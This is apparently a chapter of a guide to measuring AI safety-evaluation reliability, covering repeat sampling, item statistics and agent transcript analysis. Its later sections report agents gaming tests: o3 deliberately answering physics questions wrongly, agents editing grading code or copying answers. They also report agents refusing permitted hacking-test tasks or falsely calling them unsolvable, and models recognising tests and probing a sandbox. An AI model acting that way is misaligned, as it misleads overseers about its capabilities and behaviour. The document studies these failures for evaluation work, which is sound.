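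The log has to include the temperature because it can change the results a great deal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B's verdict changed between seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Commercial models can vary at temperature 0 too. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at that setting. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

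The exact model version matters for the same reason. If a provider updates the model halfway through 100 attempts, the measured failure rate averages the two versions' failure probabilities and may not be accurate for either version.

The log should also show whether a repeat produced a new response or only a new verdict on an old one. Larsen found that Qwen 2.5 gave the same response five times to 154 prompts, but the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed verdicts for nine of those prompts. An evaluator who didn't check whether the responses differed would attribute the mixed verdicts to Qwen.

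The log must include every attempt, even if the published score uses only the worst response. An evaluator can't calculate a failure rate from a file of selected responses, such as garak's hit log. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping all prompts and responses in order, including failed calls and retries, along with the rule for when to stop. The stopping rule can bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose an evaluator stops at the first failure and estimates $p_i$ as one divided by the number of attempts. If the item really fails 10% of the time, this estimate will average about 26%, because failures that happen early by chance pull it up.

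### Paying for repeats

Each repeat costs another response and another verdict, and for estimating an average it is usually a poor use of money. If an evaluator can afford $T$ responses in total, the variance of the average over similar items is

$$\frac{kV_b + V_w}{T},$$

which is lowest when $k=1$. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a related kind of average. Suppose the budget is 1,000 responses and both variances are 0.005. A test of 1,000 items with one attempt each has a standard error of 0.32 points. A test of 100 items with ten attempts each has a standard error of 0.74.

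*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with data from AILuminate. Three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. This is a good reason to add a second grader before repeating the first one's verdicts. But the experiment doesn't show how often the tested models would have answered differently, because it repeated only the grading of fixed responses.

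The case against repeats also depends on the evaluator being able to get more items easily and wanting only the average. In safety evaluations, there are few items about the gravest hazards because experts have to write them, and the average may not be enough because a person who wants a dangerous answer can ask again.

Larsen recommends at least three attempts per prompt, because for Llama 3.1 8B a single attempt matched the majority verdict of all 20 attempts only 92.5% of the time, and three matched it 95% of the time. Matching the majority verdict is a reasonable target for classifying prompts but a bad one for finding rare failures. If a model refuses a weapons request 14 times and complies six times, the majority verdict is a refusal, which hides the six times it complied.

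It is better to start with a few attempts at every item and then divide the remaining attempts unevenly. Messing also recommends a pilot to find out where the variation is. In Larsen's data, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text had unstable verdicts, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm, so repeating every prompt equally would have wasted many attempts. The most serious items need more attempts even if their pilot results are stable, because an evaluator needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on an item that fails 1% of the time.

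For a test of 1,000 items, the evaluator could make five attempts at each one (5,000 responses), 50 more at each of the 100 items with mixed results (5,000), and 300 at each of the 50 most serious items (15,000). The total is 25,000 responses, a twelfth of the number needed for 300 attempts at every item. The headline rate should come from the first round alone, because every item had the same number of attempts in that round. Pooling all 25,000 responses would give far too much weight to the items chosen for extra attempts because they had failed. For those items, the later attempts also give a fairer estimate of $p_i$ than the first five, since some were chosen because they happened to fail in the first round by chance.

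Developers with access to a model's weights can measure very rare failures with fewer responses. Angell and colleagues draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight them by how likely the original model was to produce each one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use this method and has to pay for all the responses that ordinary sampling requires.

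## Finding faulty test items

Model D in the last section failed one item in every run and passed the other 99. The cause could be the model or the item. Evaluators can't determine which by repeating the test, because a good response to a badly written item can be marked as a failure every time. Other models' results on the same item are more useful. If weak models pass an item that strong models fail, someone should read the item to check whether it is faulty.

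For this comparison an evaluator needs a *response matrix*, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Researchers usually write 1 in a cell if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed. In this section, therefore, 1 means a safe response, the reverse of the scoring in earlier sections.

### Four models and four items

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
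| Model E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | |
| Discrimination | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.89 | |

*Item difficulty* is the item's mean score over all the models. The name is confusing, because a higher value means an easier item. *Item discrimination* is the correlation, across models, between the score on the item and the total score on all the other items. If $x_{mj}$ is the score of model $m$ on item $j$, the discrimination is

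$$r_j=\operatorname{corr}\Big(x_{mj},\ \sum_{k\neq j}x_{mk}\Big).$$

On items 1 to 3, the four models have totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their scores on item 4 are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Subtracting the means (1.5 and 0.5) gives

$$r_4=\frac{(1.5)(-0.5)+(0.5)(-0.5)+(-0.5)(0.5)+(-1.5)(0.5)}{\sqrt{5\times 1}}=\frac{-2}{2.24}\approx -0.89.$$

The formula leaves item 4 out of the total because an item always correlates with itself. With item 4 included, the value would be −0.71.

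Item 4's discrimination suggests a problem, because only the two models that did worst on the other items passed it. The pass rates don't show this, since items 2 and 4 have the same difficulty. Perhaps somebody reversed the scoring, so that a safe response earns a 0. If so, correcting it raises the discrimination of item 2 from 0 to 0.89 and breaks the tie between Models F and G, whose totals become 3 and 1. The prompt may instead be ambiguous, and the stronger models may have read it in a way its writer didn't expect. The result could also be luck. If two of the four models passed item 4 at random, they would be the two weakest one time in six. The only way to tell which explanation is right is to read the item and the responses.

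### What OpenEval found in MMLU-Pro

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, which appeared in April 2026 and has since been revised, applies these measures to real tests. Its archive, OpenEval, contains 10.7 million responses from 444 models to 160,000 items. Each dataset includes between 11 and 252 of these models.

One of the tests is MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the knowledge test MMLU with more answer options and expert review of the questions. The researchers used 1,000 of its items and 72 models released after June 2024. Every model got the same score on 22 items, so the discrimination of those items is undefined, because it is a correlation and can't be calculated when scores don't vary. On 373 of the other 978 items, at least 80% of the models answered correctly, so much of a test designed to be difficult has become easy.

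On average, MMLU-Pro items separated strong models from weak ones better than MMLU items did, at every level of difficulty. The two tests had different sets of models, which may explain some of the difference. The hardest items, which fewer than 20% of the models passed, separated them poorly on both tests, with an average discrimination of 0.06 on MMLU-Pro and −0.02 on MMLU. Some of these questions may be too hard for all the models. Others may have a wrong answer in the key, which would make them look hard and penalise models that answer correctly.

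The discrimination values didn't depend much on the choice of models. When the researchers drew new samples from a larger pool of 122 models, the new values had an average correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. But the 90% interval for a single item was about 0.23 wide on average, so an item with a value of −0.05 may well be sound.

### Reading the suspect items

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, checked how often items with suspicious statistics are actually faulty. For nine tests, they calculated three related measures of how well each item agrees with the rest of its test, then had experts read the items with the worst values. Up to 84% of those items had evident flaws. Reading items at random finds flaws much more slowly. For example, in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions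 (about 9%) as invalid. None of the three measures found all 88.

When most models answer nearly every question correctly, a few faulty questions can change the rankings a great deal. Revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place among the models compared.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped reporting scores on this standard benchmark, partly because of an audit like this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects, in which a model edits the code and automated tests decide whether the edit works. People had validated the problems in advance, but OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) rejected correct solutions.

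OpenAI's other reason was contamination, since the leading models it tested could reproduce the original programmers' fixes. Contamination makes the faulty tests worse because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. Scores on the faulty items may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

An audit of failures can't find tests that are too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the audit examined the tasks, the models' attempts and the traces of their failures, which would have been impossible with only a table of pass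 rates.

### Items that cluster by their answers

Discrimination compares each item with the total, so it is meaningful only if the total measures one thing. *Factor analysis* is a way to check this. It is a search for groups of items that the same models tend to pass, and for a small number of underlying tendencies, called factors, that could explain those groups.

The OpenEval researchers clustered roughly 1,000 items from a deduction task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests. A typical item states which animals are afraid of which, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three clusters, largely by answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another, and those with the answers "mouse" and "cat" shared the third. A model's score therefore depends partly on which animals it tends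 to name. A model inclined to answer "wolf", perhaps because wolves are frightening, will pass many wolf items without deducing anything.

The results were better for MMLU-Pro, whose four main factors looked like kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation, rather than school subjects, as its designers intended. But the researchers treat this result as exploratory, partly because GPT-5 proposed the factor labels.

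In safety tests, a model can pass every harmful prompt by refusing. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and did a factor analysis on the 134 with complete scores. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the differences between models. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89). Scores on both had a correlation of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous.

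The contextual harm factor may have the same weakness as the bAbI clusters. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers scored by matching words. Scores on the two may correlate because they were graded the same way, rather than because both measure harm in context. The researchers say that the factor names are summaries, not validated concepts.

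### Response matrices for safety tests

Outsiders can run such checks on several safety tests because AIMS, a Stanford University lab for AI measurement, publishes the matrices. Its *Measurement Data Bank* lists 270 benchmarks with 92.1 million responses. The bank includes the scores of 81 models on each of *SimpleSafetyTests* (100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence), HarmBench (403 items) and XSTest (450 items).

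Some matrices are too small for item statistics. Stanford AIMS's *AdvPrompter* covers 50 prompts but only two systems, the same model with and without a defence. With two rows, every correlation is 1, −1 or undefined. Other matrices are incomplete. Stanford AIMS's *ReEval* has 84,327 items and 183 models, but only 37% of its cells contain a result. Raw totals in such a matrix aren't comparable, because a model that happened to get easier items will have a higher total.

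XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. If strict models pass the unsafe prompts and fail the harmless ones, and lenient models do the reverse, one of the two groups will probably have negative discrimination even though every item is sound. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen whenever a test measures more than one ability. Calculating discrimination separately for unsafe and harmless prompts fixes the problem.

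The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Suppose a harmless question about fireworks has ended up in a test that counts every refusal as a pass. The strictest models pass it by refusing, and they also have the highest totals because refusing passes every other item too. The question will then have high discrimination and look like one of the best items in the test. People can find it by rating the prompts without seeing the responses, as the Microsoft annotators did for their severity scale.

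### Duplicates

Near-copies of an item also have good item statistics. If a test contains ten versions of one request, the same models will tend to pass all ten, so each version will correlate with a total score that includes the other nine.

Software can find near-duplicate test items by comparing their texts. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) applied this method to AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests used in several of the experiments described earlier. More than 45% of its items had a near-identical partner at a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is an exact match, and more than 11% did at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, 16% at that threshold. The paper also criticizes both datasets for often using phrases such as "without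 getting caught", which few real attackers would type.

Duplicates give some requests extra weight in the average and make the margin of error too small. If AdvBench consisted of 260 distinct requests, each appearing twice, the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the one calculated from 520 items. An evaluator may still want several versions of a request, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording can greatly change a model's failure probability. The item records should then show which versions belong to the same request, so that the evaluator can average over the versions of each request before averaging over requests.

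Faults spread when researchers build new datasets from old ones. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from earlier ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. The review didn't check the prompts for errors, but an ambiguous prompt in a popular dataset has probably been copied many times. If items kept stable identifiers, researchers could apply a correction in the original to the copies.

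### Prompts that every model handles safely

Stanford AIMS marks SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes well between models. What should happen to a prompt that all 81 models refuse?

Researchers who want to rank models would drop an item that every model passes. The blog version of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, calls such an item "useless". Their paper reduced 5,255 items to 5,067 by removing those that went unanswered or had the same result for every model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also discarded items with almost no variation before choosing short versions of six safety tests.

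Both papers use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The version they chose gives model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and sets its chance of passing item $j$ at

$$P_j(\theta_m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}},$$

where $b_j$ is the item's difficulty (here a higher value does mean harder) and $a_j$ its discrimination. The information that the item provides about a model's ability is $a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)$. An item that a model passes half the time provides about 25 times as much as an equally discriminating one that it passes 99% of the time. By choosing informative items one at a time, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard from about ten items, at 1 to 3% of the cost.

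Dropping prompts that nearly every model refuses makes it possible to rank models with fewer prompts, but it is a bad way to check that a model is safe. Educational testing distinguishes tests that rank candidates from tests that check whether each one meets a fixed standard. A driving test is of the second kind, so examiners keep checking whether candidates brake at red lights even though nearly all of them do. A prompt asking for help with a nerve agent also belongs in the second kind of test. If 81 models refuse it, their refusals don't show which of them is safest, but if the 82nd complies, that may be the most important result of the evaluation.

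The next model may still fail a prompt that all 81 models passed. If the 81 were a random sample of all models, the 95% upper limit on the share that would fail the prompt would be 3.6%. They aren't a random sample, since many come from the same few developers. A compressed or retrained copy of a model can also lose refusals that the original had.

When every model passes the items that test minimum requirements, including them in the average can hide poor results on the other items. If they make up 80 of 100 items, a model that passes only half of the other 20 still scores 90%. It would be better to leave them out of the average and list any failure on them individually. An evaluator who has to save money could run them less often, but shouldn't delete them just because they don't distinguish between models.

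An item that every model passes can also be faulty. The prompt may ask for nothing harmful, or the grader may pass every response. An easy check is to send the item to a model without safety training. If that model passes too, somebody should read the prompt and the response.

### What carries over from educational testing

Simple difficulty and discrimination statistics carry over well because they need only the matrix and a few lines of code. The rules teachers learn for writing questions also carry over. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a language model to check multiple-choice tests against such rules, and found two or more violations in 64% of the MMLU questions it examined. It also checked for contamination. Contaminated questions were easier than the rest and badly written ones were harder, so flawed questions were, on average, about as difficult as questions with no flaws, and difficulty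 values alone would not have revealed them. Most safety items, however, are open-ended requests and need a different checklist.

Examiners also look for candidates who miss easy questions and get hard ones right, which can be a sign of cheating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models they had told to be especially cautious during a test. When the caution applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, the method caught 90% of the runs while also flagging 10% of honest models. It caught only 35% when the model was more cautious on every item, because the results resembled those of an ordinary, stricter model.

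The finer statistics are less reliable. A school examination may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, while a safety test has thousands of items and perhaps a hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items, and measured those items again with the other half. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that traditional estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable item values when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

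Models also change much more from year to year than pupils do. Spagliardi and colleagues stress that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested. Models are not independent candidates either. Of the 192 in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

AI testing most lacks agreement on what it measures. The *Conclusion* to Stanford AIMS's textbook points out that educational concepts such as verbal reasoning have decades of theory and evidence behind them, while AI researchers still argue about what "reasoning" means. The meaning of "safety" is probably even less settled. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and calls for measurement theory to connect what each benchmark is meant to measure with the real world.

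An evaluator who uses item response theory also accepts its definition of a good model. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on items with different discrimination. Model A and Model B, which each failed two items of ten, might therefore get different estimates. But the method would weight Model B's weapons failures by how well those two items separate models, regardless of how much harm the instructions could do.

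## Reading the transcripts of AI agents

A person can check an item in a minute when it is one prompt with one short response, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a single item. In a *capture-the-flag* task, for example, the agent has to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden string of characters, called the flag. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, until it submits the right flag or reaches a token limit. The harness usually scores the whole attempt as a pass or a fail.

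Evaluators use such tasks to find out whether a model could help someone attack real systems, so a pass is the worrying result. If a capable model fails only because a tool was broken, evaluators may wrongly conclude that the model isn't dangerous.

### What a pass or a fail can hide

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the recorded result was misleading.

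| Result | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The agent lacked a tool | Installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
| Fail | The grader rejected good answers | Overly strict limits on numerical answers made CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research, underestimate Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% |
| Fail | The model held back | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly |
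| Pass | The agent looked up the answer | Web-browsing agents found the test's own dataset online and copied from it |
| Pass | The agent interfered with the grading | Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success |

Genuine failures can also differ in severity. A coding agent that makes a syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the project both score 0.

Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents on airline customer service. They ran 13 models on it and measured the share of tasks each model completed in all five attempts. After reading transcripts, they judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. The expected answer broke the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading contained an error in the other eight. The models averaged 40.0% on the remaining 25 tasks, compared with 20.8%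 on all 50.

The researchers conclude that the original test understated what the agents could do by about half. They may be right, but the search started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the two averages imply a score of only 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing such tasks was almost certain to raise the average. The search also covered only failed runs, so it would have missed faults that let agents pass wrongly. The better evidence for their conclusion is that they checked the tasks by hand and published what was wrong with each one.

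The transcripts also showed a difference in safety between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed about the same share of tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade. Only 13 tasks involved this kind of pressure, so this ratio is uncertain.

### The seven-step method

A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a research lab that makes software for analysing them. Nobody can read thousands of these, so evaluators use *scanners*, automated checks that search stored transcripts for a stated pattern. Simple scanners look for particular words, while others have a language model read the transcript and answer a question about it.

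*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) sets out a method for building scanners and checking that they work. The paper comes from researchers at UK AISI, the nonprofit evaluator METR, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several other organisations, and its current version dates from April 2026. Its running example is a test of hacking ability with unexpectedly low scores.

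1. Define the purpose. The researchers had run agents on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. Ten runs of each task made 400 runs. They wanted to know whether anything had gone wrong that would make the results invalid.
2. Organise the logs. They removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that each model had the same number of runs on each test.
3. Read some transcripts. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had described key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. The researchers tried a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but models refused in many different words, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious ones.
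4. Refine the question. "Did the evaluation work?" became a question about whether agents were failing because they refused. The researchers also listed signs of refusal, such as an apology or a drift into unrelated activity.
5. Build a scanner. They had a language model read each transcript and put it in one of four classes.
6. Validate the scanner. They compared its classes with labels from a person.
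7. Use the results. An evaluator can count the refusals, look for tasks that provoke them, or run the refused tasks again.

For the third step, Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing some transcripts at random and others because they look odd. A success after very few steps may be a shortcut, and a run that ended close to its token limit may point to a problem with the tools. They also suggest looking at models that solved hard tasks and failed easy ones.

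These are the four classes in the refusal scanner.

| Class | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Earnestly tries to solve the task |
| Partial refusal | Refuses at some point but still makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | Keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

The scanner read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later, and stopping at the first refusal would have misclassified those runs. In early versions, the scanner model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to make clear that its job was to grade.

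### How good was the refusal scanner?

Two numbers describe a scanner's errors. *Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the behaviour. *Recall* is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags, which is the same thing as a grader's sensitivity. The $F_1$ score combines them,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

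and equals 1 for a perfect scanner. On 400 labelled samples, Dubois and colleagues report an $F_1$ of 0.998 for telling refusals from other runs, and an accuracy of 99.0% for choosing among the four classes. It isn't clear which model earned these figures. The text names GPT-5 as the scanner and in the next sentence gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4. This matters because, by the paper's own advice, an evaluator who changes the scanner model has to validate the scanner again.

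The figures are excellent, but they come from an easy case in which refusals were common. An $F_1$ of 0.998 on 400 samples is possible only if the scanner made a single mistake and at least 200 of the samples were refusals. The other runs, 200 at most, are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, about half of the flags would be wrong if only one run in a hundred were a refusal.

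A single researcher wrote the labels because the team considered refusal fairly objective. When the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They then widened "indirect refusal" to include claims that the task was unsolvable. As a result, the scanner could count a correct report of a faulty task as a refusal, even though the purpose of the analysis was to find out what had gone wrong. The researchers ran the revised scanner against the existing labels but give no new figures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using a fresh set of labelled transcripts for the final check, because a scanner adjusted to fit one set will probably do worse on others.

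Software now handles much of the routine work. Dubois and colleagues built their example in Inspect Scout, which UK AISI and Meridian Labs developed as a companion to Inspect. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the tool's ready-made scanners, which look for refusals, signs of evaluation awareness, and attempts to use commands that aren't installed. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Scout*, the tool can also read logs from other programs and compare a scanner's results with human labels. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes Docent, software that reads an evaluation's transcripts and explains which failures or faults in the environment are driving the results. Kirgis and colleagues used Docent for their work on τ-Bench. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* announced another open-source tool, Transect, which helps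 evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Refusals and surrender in 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025, UK AISI published a check of its own hacking tests. It had given nine models 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers, which the institute calls A and B, and dated from February 2024 to May 2025. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

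The institute's researchers started by reading failed attempts at ten of the tasks. They then measured how long the transcripts in the whole collection were, what kinds of message they contained and how often the agents used each tool. They also searched for set phrases. Finally, they had GPT-4.1 read the models' messages one at a time in a small subset of attempts and mark whether each contained a statement such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided".

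| Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Outright refusal | About 30% of model B4's attempts and 10% of B5's |
| Warning about the developer's usage policy | 31% of B5's attempts |
| Giving up, asking for help or telling the user what to do | 20–60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 on ten unsolved tasks |
| Messages without a tool call | More than a quarter of those from B1, B2 and B3 |
| Little use of the reasoning mode despite a "high" setting | A3 and A4 |

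The length of the transcripts revealed the worst of these faults. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted the refusal as a flag. It called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and the harness kept replying that the flag was wrong.

Each of those attempts counted as a failure to hack the system. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had refused. Leaving out the refusals wouldn't settle this. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, refuses 30 and solves 14. It succeeds in 14% of all attempts and 20% of those it doesn't refuse, but neither figure is a good estimate of what it could do if it never refused, because the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

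Broken tools were not the main problem. Every model managed to use every tool, and errors in reading the agents' tool calls were negligible. Models B1, B2 and B3 made the fewest tool calls, and B2 and B3 often wrote long messages explaining why they should stop. UK AISI thought different instructions might have led these three models to use their tools more, but it didn't test this.

The checks also disagreed about B5. The phrase search found refusals in 10% of B5's attempts, while GPT-4.1 found almost none. GPT-4.1 read only a subset of the attempts, and UK AISI reported GPT-4.1's results as a share of messages, so one refusal in a transcript of 300 messages would barely change the figure. More than 75% of B5's messages also had no commentary for GPT-4.1 to read. An evaluator who used only GPT-4.1 would have thought B5 had no problem with refusals.

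UK AISI spot-checked the scanner's output but didn't measure its error rate. Scanning 90 failed attempts cost about £30 per statement, so scanning all 6,390 attempts would cost roughly £2,100 per statement, or somewhat less because successful attempts are shorter. UK AISI first gave the scanner whole transcripts, but found it more reliable on single messages. The refusal scanner in the seven-step paper did well with whole transcripts, perhaps because it used a newer model.

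UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account for general readers, mentions the 10% refusal rate and the policy warnings but omits the most serious fault in the data, B4's 30%.

### Passes that came from shortcuts

CAISI looked for the opposite error, successes that shouldn't count. It searched its old logs for cases where a model had exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the test worked. Hamin and Edelman report the results in *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025).

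| Test | Shortcut | Share of all runs that passed this way, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found a solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked at a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without fixing the problem | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

The shares are percentages of all runs, including failures, so invalid passes make up a larger share of successes. CAISI's counts for SWE-bench Verified add up to seven invalid passes in about 2,490 runs by five models. If the models had solved half of the tasks, about 0.6% of their successes would have been invalid.

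All four figures are lower bounds. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models read each transcript, along with a rubric with examples, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence that the agent had taken a shortcut from 1 to 10. CAISI kept cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every success that it reported as invalid. The human check removed false alarms from the count but couldn't add cases that the models had missed.

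CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with scanners that report too many cases, because people can discard false alarms but will never see a case the scanner missed. Giving the scanners the intended solution helped considerably. Competition organisers hide flags in odd places, and without the solution the scanners often misclassified legitimate work as a shortcut.

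Failed shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests for SWE-bench Verified, which made no difference because the harness restores the tests before grading. A table of passes and fails would not show these attempts, although an evaluator might well want to know which models make them.

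Invalid passes as rare as those on Cybench hardly change an average score, but they can change a claim about what a model can do. UK AISI's hacking study counted a task as solved if one of ten attempts succeeded, so a single shortcut could earn a model credit for a hard task. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks. Those tasks would have looked easy in every comparison, and the remedy was to repair them.

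Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking up a solution shouldn't count as a win, because a test is supposed to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, and a company's network doesn't have published solutions as old competition tasks do. This seems right for a test of skill. People may object that a real attacker would also look up an answer, and that CAISI's instructions for Cybench hadn't forbidden it. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent will do with an open internet connection would have good reason to count the lookup as a result. CAISI has since taken its coding tests offline, limited internet access in its cybersecurity tests, and rewritten its instructions to state what agents may not do. The clearer rules also reduced the scanners' false alarms.

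### Signs that a model recognises a test

AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. Dubois and colleagues report that its error messages contained the full path to the test's files, which included the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only after the test was in use, when Transluce analysed transcripts. A model that read one of these messages could infer that nobody would really be harmed, or that somebody was watching, and might comply or refuse for that reason.

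No one could have found the problem from the AgentHarm scores, but anyone could find it in the recorded tool outputs. An evaluator with the transcripts can also compare runs with and without the message. This comparison is only suggestive, because runs with errors differ in other ways, so it is safer to remove the clue and run the test again.

Clues of this kind are hard to remove completely. In April 2026, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) to see what it could learn. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

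Inspect Scout's scanner for evaluation awareness labels each transcript "yes", "no" or "unsure" and notes whether the model raised the subject only in its reasoning. It looks for words such as "test" and "scenario" and for remarks about the purpose of the exercise. The word "test" is weak evidence when the agent is testing software, so Dubois and colleagues advise comparing the rate in evaluations with the rate in real use. Even a clear remark doesn't show that the model behaved differently because it suspected an evaluation.

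*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined evaluation awareness alongside a test of whether models would sabotage safety research. The researchers measured how often four models distinguished tests from real use unprompted, and how well they could do it. They had the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so they had less evidence about what GPT-5 had noticed. In a later round of the same work, UK AISI called evaluation awareness an important limitation of its results.

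### What scanners miss and what they invent

Refusals are relatively easy to detect, because the agent usually says that it is refusing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examines the harder question of whether the agent or the test was at fault in a failed run. The scanner had to compare the airline's policy, the expected answer and the agent's actions for each run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used scanners to identify the exact commands an agent had used to take a shortcut in 169 transcripts. The researchers had inserted shortcuts into at least some of these transcripts.

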